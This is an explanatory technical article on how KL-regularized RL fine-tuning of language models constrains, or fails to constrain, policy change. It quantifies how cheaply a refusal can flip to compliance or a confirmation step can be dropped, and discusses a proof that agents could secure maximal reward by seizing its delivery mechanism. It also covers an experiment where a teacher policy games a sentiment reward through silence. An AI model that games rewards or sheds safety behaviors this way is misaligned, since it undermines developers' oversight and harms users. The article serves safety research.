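# Why KL regularization can miss rare pivotal decisions and heavy-tailed reward errors

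## What KL regularization does and what it is meant to prevent

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model so that its outputs earn higher scores. KL regularization, a standard component of this training, lowers the score in proportion to how far the model has moved from a fixed starting point. Developers include it because the scores never exactly match what they want and because the starting model has behavior worth keeping. But this distance is an average over everything the model might write, so it can stay small even when the model reverses one decisive choice, for instance by complying where it used to refuse, or when a few extremely rare outputs with enormous scores become less rare.

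### Policy, reference model and reward

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one, and the process repeats until the text ends. The probability of the complete output is the product of the drawn tokens' probabilities, so for a given prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs. The policy, $\pi$, is this distribution for the model in training. The penalty compares the policy with the reference model, $\pi_0$, a fixed distribution that usually comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes.

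In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, which developers fit to human judgments of which of two texts is better before training the policy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing the final number with a known solution. Both methods train the policy on a proxy reward $U$, while the designers care about a true utility $V$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the relation as $U = V + X$, where $X$ is the reward error. They attribute the error in RLHF to causes such as insufficient data and human biases, and consider some error unavoidable.

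### The divergence and the objective

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The fraction, called the density ratio, is how many times more likely output $y$ is under the policy than under the reference model. The formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.72, in probability. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, because an output the policy has stopped producing contributes nothing to the sum directly, while one the policy produces often and the reference model almost never does contributes a great deal.

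Training then aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward one nat of divergence must bring in to be worth it. Some developers fix $\beta$. Others adjust it during training to hold the divergence near a target. "KL limit" will cover both cases: the largest divergence the policy is allowed, or the one it ends up with under a given penalty.

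With $\beta = 0$ the best policy puts all its probability on whichever output has the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. If one reply is truly the best, plain reward maximization still leaves a model that can produce nothing else. With $\beta$ above zero the optimum is a different object:

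$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{U(y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, then divides by the constant $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the definition of the divergence shows that the training objective equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, so a policy maximizes the objective by matching $\pi^*$, which makes the second term zero.

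Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior, the factor $e^{U/\beta}$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Training approximates that posterior, a procedure called variational inference. This interpretation explains why regularized models stay fluent and varied, because two outputs with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, however small $\beta$ is. The result also depends on the evidence being accurate, since a large error in $U$ enters the exponent just as a large gain in $V$ would. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not yet explain why expected reward has been observed to grow roughly with the square root of the divergence in RLHF runs.

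### A two-token example

Suppose a prompt allows only four replies, each two tokens long, made of "Yes" or "No" followed by a full stop or an exclamation mark. The reference model begins with "Yes" 90% of the time and picks either mark with equal probability. The reward is 1 for "No" with a full stop and 0 for everything else. With $\beta$ set to 0.5, the rewarded reply's reference probability is multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

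| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Probability under the optimal policy | Log of the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes. | 0.45 | 0 | 0.341 | −0.277 |
| Yes! | 0.45 | 0 | 0.341 | −0.277 |
| No. | 0.05 | 1 | 0.280 | 1.723 |
| No! | 0.05 | 0 | 0.038 | −0.277 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is a KL divergence of 0.283 nats, and the expected reward rises from 0.05 to 0.28. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor would be about 22,000, and the optimal policy would produce the rewarded reply 99.9% of the time, with a divergence of 2.99 nats.

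The same 0.283 nats can be counted token by token. Because the probability of an output is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence splits accordingly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

This is the chain rule, where $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. The divergence over whole outputs is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. In the example, the optimal policy raises the probability of opening with "No" from 0.10 to 0.318, a divergence of 0.179 nats. The punctuation probabilities after "Yes" are unchanged, so they add nothing. After "No", the probability of a full stop rises from 0.5 to 0.881, a divergence of 0.328 nats, but the policy opens with "No" only 31.8% of the time, so this adds 0.104 nats. The total is 0.283 nats.

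Two features of the rule matter for what follows. First, it weights each divergence by how often the policy itself produces the text leading up to it. If the policy had opened with "No" once in a thousand replies, the same change in punctuation would have added about 0.0003 nats. Second, only the sum counts. An average of 0.001 nats per token over an 8,000-token chain of reasoning adds up to 8 nats, whether the divergence is spread across the tokens or concentrated at a single position.

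### What the penalty is for

According to Kwa and colleagues, the main purpose of KL regularization in RLHF is to limit the damage from reward-model errors. A reward model learns from a certain range of texts, and its scores are reliable mostly within that range. Holding the policy near the reference model is meant to keep its outputs in that range, where the error $X$ is hopefully small. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true performance began to fall once the divergence grew too large. The penalty protects only indirectly, because it does not reduce $X$ and helps only to the extent that a low divergence keeps the policy among outputs that the reward model scores correctly.

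The other purpose is to preserve what the reference model already does well. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists language drift and catastrophic forgetting, alongside over-optimization of the reward, among the problems the KL term should mitigate. If earlier training taught the reference model to refuse dangerous requests, the penalty applies to departures from that behavior too. But the formula doesn't weight changes by how serious they are, so a nat of divergence from abandoning a refusal adds the same penalty as a nat from laying out equations in a new way.

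*Where to Look* (2026) reports a case where reinforcement learning weakened a habit the model already had, despite a KL penalty. The model explores a scene to reach a target viewpoint and must decide when to stop. Its stopping-error rate was 2.4% before reinforcement learning, 10.9% after training with $\beta = 0.05$, and 23.5% with the looser $\beta = 0.01$. Overall success fell from 24.8% to 15.0% and 9.4%, respectively. The tighter penalty reduced the loss, but the stopping-error rate still more than quadrupled.

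How much a strong KL penalty preserves depends on what was already in the reference model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model at KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 and compared the results with a method that replays verified solutions found during training. On a pantry-planning task, $\beta = 0.3$ kept the diversity score at 0.931, close to the initial model's 0.91. The model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, slightly more than replay did. On a mathematical task, the same coefficient cut that success rate to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for replay.

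### Current practice

Most of the documented runs from 2025 and 2026 considered here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and scores each against the group's average. GRPO's original default KL coefficient was $\beta = 0.04$, but recent values are mostly far lower. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first widely known reasoning model, gives 0.001. *Euston* (2026) uses the same value, describes it as low, and for that reason measures general capabilities afterwards. *Through the Valley* (2025) uses 0.0001.

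With a reward between 0 and 1, coefficients this small restrain the policy very little. At $\beta = 0.001$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability ratio of a correct answer to an incorrect one by $e^{1000}$. No real run gets near that optimum, and GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so the exact exponent means little. But at such a coefficient, the length of training and the size of each update do more than the penalty to limit how far the policy optimizes the reward.

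DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the variant that used reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measured distance from the model that training started from. Small divergences from successive references can add up to a large divergence from the original.

The divergence in nats depends on the reward, the length of the outputs and how long training runs, as well as on $\beta$, so the values of $\beta$ above don't imply a typical figure. It also depends on the implementation. Computing the divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible output, so training software estimates it from samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the common estimators. One, k1, takes the log of the density ratio at each sampled token; OpenAI's InstructGPT used it. Another,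 k3, adds a correction that keeps every estimate from going negative; DeepSeekMath used it. Both are right on average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that classic RLHF subtracts the estimate from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the training loss.

That placement changes what the penalty does. Shah and colleagues derived the gradients for the four combinations, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Only k1 in the reward gives the true gradient of the divergence over whole outputs. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's expected gradient is zero, so on average it provides no regularization, even when $\beta$ is large. GRPO's usual choice, k3 in the loss, trained stably but in effect minimizes a token-level divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference model's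 tokens. The optimum above therefore solves the stated objective but only loosely describes what a typical GRPO run optimizes. In both stable configurations, lower coefficients gave higher scores on the training task.

Many training recipes now omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning will diverge far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets $\beta$ to zero because earlier work found that the penalty can hurt when the reward is exact, and *Learning When to Think* (2026) does so to leave room for behaviors that the starting model rarely shows. The measured gains can be slight. *AGPO* (2026) found first-attempt accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark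 of 77.2% without the penalty, 76.8% with a coefficient of 0.0005 and 76.3% with 0.001, though very long training without the penalty eventually made the model worse.

These arguments address the penalty's first purpose, keeping the policy where a learned reward model is reliable, much better than its second, preserving existing behavior. A program that checks answers removes most of the error about whether they are correct, so the first purpose matters less. But the program does not score refusals or other habits the task does not exercise, so without a penalty nothing in the objective preserves them.

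Some recent methods keep the KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses it with a corrected estimator and varies its strength by domain, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO without a KL term collapsed when reward arrived only at the end of a task. Its experiments had no separate reference model, so the penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch of data. Shah and colleagues also found that the term steadied training when the data came from outdated versions of the policy. However, a stronger penalty does not always make training steadier. In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the run with a penalty weight of 0.04 spent about 200 steps producing long, often nonsensical answers, while the run with a weight of 0.001 did not.

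Some constraint on the policy remains even without the KL penalty. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that learning from the policy's own samples keeps each update close to the previous policy, though this does not limit how far the policy can move over many updates. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a DAPO-trained model with its base model and found almost no divergence at more than 83% of token positions, even though the training objective did not penalize divergence.

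## What it costs to change one decision

Whether to refuse or comply is often a pivotal decision, meaning that one or a few tokens determine what kind of output follows. The minimum KL divergence needed to change this decision depends on how often the reference model refuses and how often the policy does.

### The minimum for a two-outcome change

Fix a prompt and sort all possible outputs into two groups, those in which some event $E$ happens (say, the model complies) and those in which it doesn't. Let $p$ be the reference model's probability of the event and $q$ the policy's. The chain rule, which split the divergence by token in the two-token example, can also split it by group. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) states the general form: the divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence of the first variable plus the expected divergence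 of everything else given that variable. With "did $E$ happen?" as the first variable, this becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = d(q\,\|\,p) + q\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid E)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid E)\big) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid \bar E)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid \bar E)\big),$$

where $\bar E$ means that the event does not happen and

$$d(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

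The last two terms of the first formula are divergences, so they cannot be negative. Changing the event's probability from $p$ to $q$ therefore requires a KL divergence of at least $d(q\,\|\,p)$. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which replacing detailed outcomes with a coarser description (here, whether the event happened) never increases the KL divergence.

We can reach this minimum by multiplying the reference probability of every complying output by $q/p$ and that of every other output by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The two groups then have total probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, and the relative probabilities within each group don't change, so the last two terms are zero. The new policy complies more often, but its complying outputs have the same distribution as the reference model's complying outputs.

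*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) proves more generally that, among all distributions that give a feature a required average, exactly one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. It is typically an exponential reweighting of that model. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) treats the case $q = 1$, where the policy with the smallest divergence discards every output outside the event and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Its divergence from the original model is $\ln(1/p)$.

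When the reward is 1 for the event and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy under KL-regularized training is this same minimum-divergence policy. Tan and Hong (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that its divergence from the reference model then equals the two-outcome formula applied to the two models' success rates. In the two-token example, the probability of the rewarded reply rose from 5% to 28%, and $d(0.28\,\|\,0.05)$ gives the same 0.283 nats.

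### Prices

The table gives the minimum divergence, in nats, for raising an event from the probability on the left to the one at the top.

| Probability under the reference model | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Raised to 99% | Raised to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.51 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 1.61 | 4.50 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 2.76 | 6.78 | 6.91 |
| One in a million | 1.06 | 6.21 | 13.62 | 13.82 |
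| One in a billion | 1.75 | 9.67 | 20.46 | 20.72 |

Changing a model that refuses a request 99% of the time into one that complies half the time takes 1.6 nats of KL divergence, and making it comply 99% of the time takes 4.5. The divergence needed to make an event certain grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so making the event a thousand times rarer adds just 6.9 nats. A one-in-a-million event takes 13.8 nats to make certain. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the divergence becomes infinite only when the reference model gives the event no probability at all. Language models ordinarily give every token some probability, so this rarely happens unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens.

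Removing a rare behavior adds far less KL divergence than introducing one. If the reference model asks for confirmation before a risky step in 5% of its outputs, a policy that never asks can have a KL divergence from it as low as $\ln(1/0.95)$, about 0.05 nats.

For comparison, best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the initial model is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used $n$ up to 60,000, which gives about 10 nats, while $n = 1{,}000$ gives about 6. So turning a 99% refusal rate into a 99% compliance rate can take less divergence than picking the best of 1,000 outputs.

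A particular long string can have a probability so small that even its logarithm is large in magnitude, so producing the string even occasionally can require a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and their best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama chat model. Using that string in 1% of outputs would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and using it always would require about 1,340. An event such as "the model complies" requires much less because it includes an enormous number of different outputs, and their probabilities add up.

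### How one token can carry the whole cost

The cheapest policy changes token probabilities only where a token affects the chance of the event. This is easiest to see when the policy makes the event certain. Write $P_0(E\mid y_{\le t})$ for the probability that the event will happen if the reference model continues from the text up to and including token $t$. By Bayes' rule, the cheapest policy is

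$$\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = \pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{P_0(E\mid y_{\le t})}{P_0(E\mid y_{<t})}.$$

A token that doubles the chance of the event becomes twice as likely, and tokens that don't change that chance keep their original probability. Once the text determines whether the event occurs, the fraction equals 1 for every later token, so the policy matches the reference model from then on. The same holds when $q$ is below 1, with a slightly longer fraction.

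Suppose the first word of a reply decides whether the model complies. The reference model opens with "Sure" 1% of the time and then always complies; otherwise it opens with "Sorry" and always refuses. A policy that opens with "Sure" 99% of the time, but continues from either opening exactly as the reference model does, has a KL divergence of 4.5 nats at the first token and zero at every later token. Averaged over a 500-token reply, that is 0.009 nats per token, which looks negligible.

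*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) reports an experiment in which early choices redirected what followed. The trained policies played a teacher in a chat, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20, and often gave empty responses. Staying silent added little divergence, which the paper takes as a sign of how successfully the policy had redirected the conversation. In a longer chat with the same total budget, empty responses were about as frequent with the budget of 10 and more frequent with the budget of 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. The paper advises practitioners to think in terms of total divergence instead of divergence per token, though the total does not show which decision the divergence came from.

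### Drift of wording

A policy can also diverge from the reference model without reversing any decision, just by favoring slightly different words. Suppose that at each of 500 tokens the reference model is evenly split between two synonyms, and the policy picks one of them 57% of the time. Each token adds about 0.01 nats of KL divergence, so the whole reply has about 5 nats. A reader would probably notice nothing, yet this policy has a larger KL divergence than the one that turned 99% refusal into 99% compliance.

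| | Reversed refusal | Drift of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence at the first token | 4.5 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Divergence at each later token | 0 | 0.01 nats |
| Total over 500 tokens | 4.5 nats | 5 nats |
| Change in what the reply does | From refusing to complying | None |

Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without raising either the proxy reward or the true one, while very small, well-targeted changes can alter behavior substantially with little divergence. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar amount of optimization, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods. The divergences given above are minimums, and a real run will usually use more for any given change.

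A KL limit loose enough to permit ordinary rewording over long outputs is also loose enough to permit a reversed decision. Tightening the limit to 1 nat would rule out the 4.5-nat reversal on that prompt, but it would also restrict drift to an average of 0.002 nats per token over 500 tokens. Training also averages the divergence over prompts, so a change confined to a few prompts can diverge even further on those prompts without exceeding the limit.

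A proof in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) relies on widespread changes incurring a larger KL penalty than changes to a few tokens. The method trains a model without an answer key by rewarding agreement with the majority answer among the model's own samples. The model could then score well by always giving the same answer, which changes only the few answer tokens and so incurs little KL penalty. To prevent this, the method excludes those tokens from both the reward signal and the KL term. According to the paper, the model won't degrade its reasoning to force agreement instead, because the penalty for doing so would grow at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

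That argument depends on degraded reasoning differing from the reference model's at a fixed share of positions. If one early token can lead the reference model into a stock line of reasoning, later tokens need not diverge from what it would produce, so the total KL divergence need not grow with length.

### Several routes to the same decision

The $p$ in the formula is the total probability of all outputs in which the event happens. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, likewise defines the reference model's success probability as the chance that a complete sampled output earns the reward. The probability of one conspicuous token can be a very poor estimate of $p$.

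Suppose the reference model opens a reply with "Sure" only once in 10,000 times. If that were the only way it complied, raising compliance to 99% would require a KL divergence of at least 9.1 nats. But the model also opens 2% of its replies by discussing the background of the request, and half of those end in compliance. The true probability of compliance is therefore $p = 0.0001 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.0101$, and the minimum KL divergence is 4.5 nats.

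The lowest-KL policy mostly takes the second route. It raises the probability of the background opening from 2% to 98%, which accounts for nearly all of the 3.8 nats at the first token. After that opening, it complies almost every time, compared with half the time for the reference model, which adds another 0.7 nats. "Sure" still opens fewer than 1% of replies, so someone who watched only that word would conclude that the model almost never complies, even though it complies 99% of the time.

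The probability of the conspicuous token can also overstate $p$, as when the reference model often opens with "Sure" and then declines. The change then requires more KL divergence than that probability implies.

### When the reward pays for the change

A low minimum cost means that a policy can make the change within a given KL limit. Whether the training objective favors the change depends on the reward. Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy's formula, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, gives

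$$\ln\pi^*(y) = \ln\pi_0(y) + \frac{U(y)}{\beta} + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every output. Subtracting the equation for one output from that for another removes $c$. If every complying output earns the reward $U_1$ and every other output earns $U_0$, the two groups obey the same relation:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{U_1-U_0}{\beta}.$$

The ratio $q/(1-q)$ is the odds of the event, so training shifts the log-odds by the reward difference divided by $\beta$. Raising the probability from 1% to 99% moves the log-odds from −4.6 to +4.6, which takes a reward difference of about $9.2\beta$.

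The optimal policy raises the event's probability from 1% to 99% only when the reward difference reaches $9.2\beta$, twice what the table might suggest. The full move adds 4.5 nats of KL and raises the probability by 0.98, so a difference of $4.6\beta$ is enough to offset the total penalty. But the last few percentage points add much more KL than the first few, so at $4.6\beta$ the optimal policy stops at 50%.

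With the KL coefficients in *DeepSeek-R1* (0.001) and *Through the Valley* (0.0001), the reward differences needed to change one decision are tiny compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

| Change in probability | Shift in log-odds | Reward difference needed at β = 0.001 | Reward difference needed at β = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 4.6 | 0.0046 | 0.00046 |
| 1% to 99% | 9.2 | 0.0092 | 0.00092 |
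| One in a million to 50% | 13.8 | 0.0138 | 0.00138 |
| One in a million to 99% | 18.4 | 0.0184 | 0.00184 |

At GRPO's original default coefficient of 0.04, raising a decision's probability from 1% to 99% would take a reward difference of 0.37, a substantial part of a reward that runs from 0 to 1. At 0.001, it would take only 0.0092. The first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 included a bonus equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, so a difference of 0.0092 in that bonus is about nine words in a thousand. With a coefficient of 0.0, as in *DeepTool* (2026), any consistent reward difference, however small, favors the change, and no KL penalty limits it.

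These figures don't account for GRPO dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples. Mroueh worked out the effect of this rescaling for rewards of 0 and 1, without the clipping that GRPO normally applies to updates. The shift in log-odds becomes roughly $1/(\beta s)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the previous policy. Because $s$ is at most 0.5, the rescaling at least doubles the shift. At a success rate of 1%, $s$ is about 0.1, so one exact round of optimization would raise success to 99% even with $\beta = 1.09$.

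DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps, so the shifts in log-odds from each period add up under the ideal rule. Over the run's 26 periods, a consistent reward difference of about 0.00035, before any rescaling, would be enough to move a decision's probability from 1% to 99%.

When rewards vary within each group, the shift depends on what else training can change. Suppose a program marks answers right or wrong, and the reference model is right 60% of the time when it writes code and 50% when it doesn't. If training could change only the decision to write code, the average rewards would replace $U_1$ and $U_0$. At $\beta = 0.001$ the shift would be 100, enough to make writing code practically certain. If training can also change everything after the decision, the optimal policy gives almost only correct answers with or without code, so the advantage of writing code nearly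 disappears. The shift is then $\ln(0.6/0.5)$, or about 0.18. Real training lies somewhere between these cases. Early in a run, before the policy is reliably correct either way, the difference in average rewards probably gives the better estimate.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces lost diversity to the same objective. With a low KL coefficient, the optimal policy tends to concentrate on a single kind of solution. But outputs with equal reward keep their relative odds at any coefficient, so even though reversing a refusal may add only 4.5 nats of KL divergence, the optimal policy will not make that change unless complying has a higher reward than refusing.

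The model must also sample a change before training can reinforce it. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question when training R1-Zero, so a choice with a probability of 1% appears in at least one of the 16 about 15% of the time. A one-in-a-million choice would appear about five times among the roughly 5.3 million outputs in the entire run, if its probability stayed the same. Making such a choice certain would add only 13.8 nats of KL divergence, as the table shows, but five samples may be too few for the model to learn that the choice increases reward.

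## How the reference model's own probabilities set the cost

The KL penalty for an action depends on the action's probability under the reference model, so it protects against a bad action only to the extent that the reference model makes that action improbable. If trusted people would never do something but the reference model assigns it a probability of one in a thousand, a policy that always does it incurs a KL penalty of just 6.9 nats. A reference model can also assign good actions too little probability, which can make the penalty so large that the policy never learns them.

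### The trusted policy and its imitation

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell study the first error in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, July 2025). They distinguish the trusted policy, which is the behavior designers would ideally regularize to, from the reference model, which is a predictor that imitates that policy. The trusted policy might be the behavior of the people whose actions make up the training data, and designers need to trust it only to avoid particular bad outcomes.

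Imitation training reduces the trusted policy's KL divergence from the reference model, and the KL penalty limits the trained policy's divergence from it. Even when both divergences are small, the trained policy's divergence from the trusted policy can be infinite, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

Suppose the trusted policy never deletes a backup, and the reference model does so once in a million times. The trusted policy's divergence from the reference model is about 0.000001 nats, so the reference model imitates the trusted policy almost perfectly by the measure used to train it. A policy that always deletes the backup has a divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference model and an infinite divergence from the trusted policy. A policy identical to the reference model has a KL penalty of zero, but its divergence from the trusted policy is also infinite.

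### Why a careful predictor leaves room for unprecedented behavior

In familiar situations, more training data drives the probability of an unwanted action toward zero, but the KL divergence required to make that action certain rises slowly. Suppose a clerk has asked for approval on each of $n$ requests, and a Bayesian predictor initially considered every frequency of skipping approval equally likely. The predictor's probability that the clerk skips approval next time is $1/(n+2)$. Making that one skip certain adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence after 10,000 requests and 13.8 after a million.

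More data may not increase the KL divergence from behaving differently in unfamiliar situations. Suppose every request so far has been in English, and the predictor has two hypotheses: the clerk always asks for approval, or the clerk asks until the first request in Welsh and never again. Both predict the whole record perfectly, so their relative weights don't change. If the second hypothesis began with a millionth of the weight, it still has that weight when the first Welsh request arrives. A policy that skips approval from then on has a total divergence of 13.8 nats, however many requests follow, because the first skip rules out the first hypothesis and the second predicts every later skip.

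*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves a general version for Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could generate the data. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs get more weight. The agent takes actions, receives observations, and has a utility function $U$ that scores its whole history from 0 to 1.

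1. Choose an event $E$ that has just happened for the first time.
2. Take any program in the predictor's mixture and modify it. It predicts as before until $E$ happens, then switches to a policy $\pi^\dagger$ that a search has found to score above some target $v$.
3. The modification lengthens the program by at most $\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d$ bits. Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and $d$ covers the code for searching and switching. The number $v\xi$, the target multiplied by the predictor's probability for the history so far, tells the search when to stop.
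4. The original and modified programs gave identical predictions until now, so the data cannot have favored either. The modified one keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Since this holds for every program, the modified programs together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.
5. The predictor $\xi$ therefore gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi^\dagger$ gives it. The density ratio never exceeds $2^{\Delta}$, which yields

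$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger \,\|\, \xi) \le \Delta \ln 2.$$

The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound in nats, but the proof supports this one.

Each extra bit of program adds at most 0.69 nats, so if the additions took 100 bytes of code, the bound would be 555 nats, far above the limits of 10 and 20 nats in the paper's experiment. The theorem is still strong because the bound doesn't grow with the agent's lifetime, but the total allowed by a per-token limit does. At 0.001 nats per token, that total reaches 555 nats after 555,000 tokens. The agent could also match the reference model exactly until $E$ happens, which by the chain rule would leave its entire allowance for afterwards.

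The bound also doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data only uses up the simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the arrival of a particular time step, which is always unprecedented and sometimes very easy to describe, as with a large round number. That step could be extremely far away, but a policy can use the current step instead. Describing it takes only about $\log_2 t$ bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends, or roughly 28 nats after a trillion steps.

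The theorem also needs several assumptions before it says anything about safety:

- The reference model has to reason like Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly. The paper treats it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and argues that trouble there should worry people whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded.
- Near-maximal utility has to be bad. The paper takes this from earlier work, and its main example is an agent that secures maximal reward by taking control of the mechanism that delivers it.
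- The utility function has to be simple. This holds when the agent receives its reward as an observation and $U$ merely adds up the rewards.
- The optimizer has to be capable. The theorem proves that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, and an ideal optimizer would do at least as well, but actual training might not find it.

Replacing KL with total variation distance can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.01 on it lets a policy take an action 1% of the time even if the reference model gives that action zero probability, whereas any finite KL limit rules that action out. The paper proves that, under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the flawed utility gain probability, even when the reference model is a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

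### The silent teacher

The paper's experiment with the chat teacher that often gave empty responses tests for the same weakness in a real language model. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model, generates the student's replies and is also the teacher's reference model. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scores how positive it is from 0 to 1, and the teacher receives that score as reward. The conversation ends at 256 tokens.

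The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the policy found a strategy with enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a coefficient high enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. They then built a KL limit into the network itself, which sets how much of the remaining allowance to use at each token. They trained three policies with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

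The policies' empty responses make sense because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so mutual silence brings a steady reward. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the policy also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and hence more rewards, into the 256 tokens. A limit of 10 nats was too tight for the new spacing or reliable silence, but the policy still used almost all of it moving toward silence, with moderate success. Much of the divergence came in the first few responses, as expected for a policy that diverges mainly when it switches to a simple pattern.

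GPT-3.5 Turbo judged pairs of transcripts. The untrained reference model's teaching won 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policies and 84.7% with the 10-nat policies, and the 10-nat policies won 82.3% of comparisons with the 20-nat ones. Teaching therefore got worse under both limits, and more so under the looser one.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that these policies are further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A policy that always stays silent would diverge by more than 10 nats from any source in which fewer than one conversation in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$) looks like that, and the paper considers real conversations of this kind even rarer. But this is a guess about the training data, and the argument is strongest for a policy that nearly always goes silent. For a policy that goes silent half the time, the two-outcome formula guarantees a divergence above 10 nats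 only if such conversations make up fewer than about one in two billion in the source.

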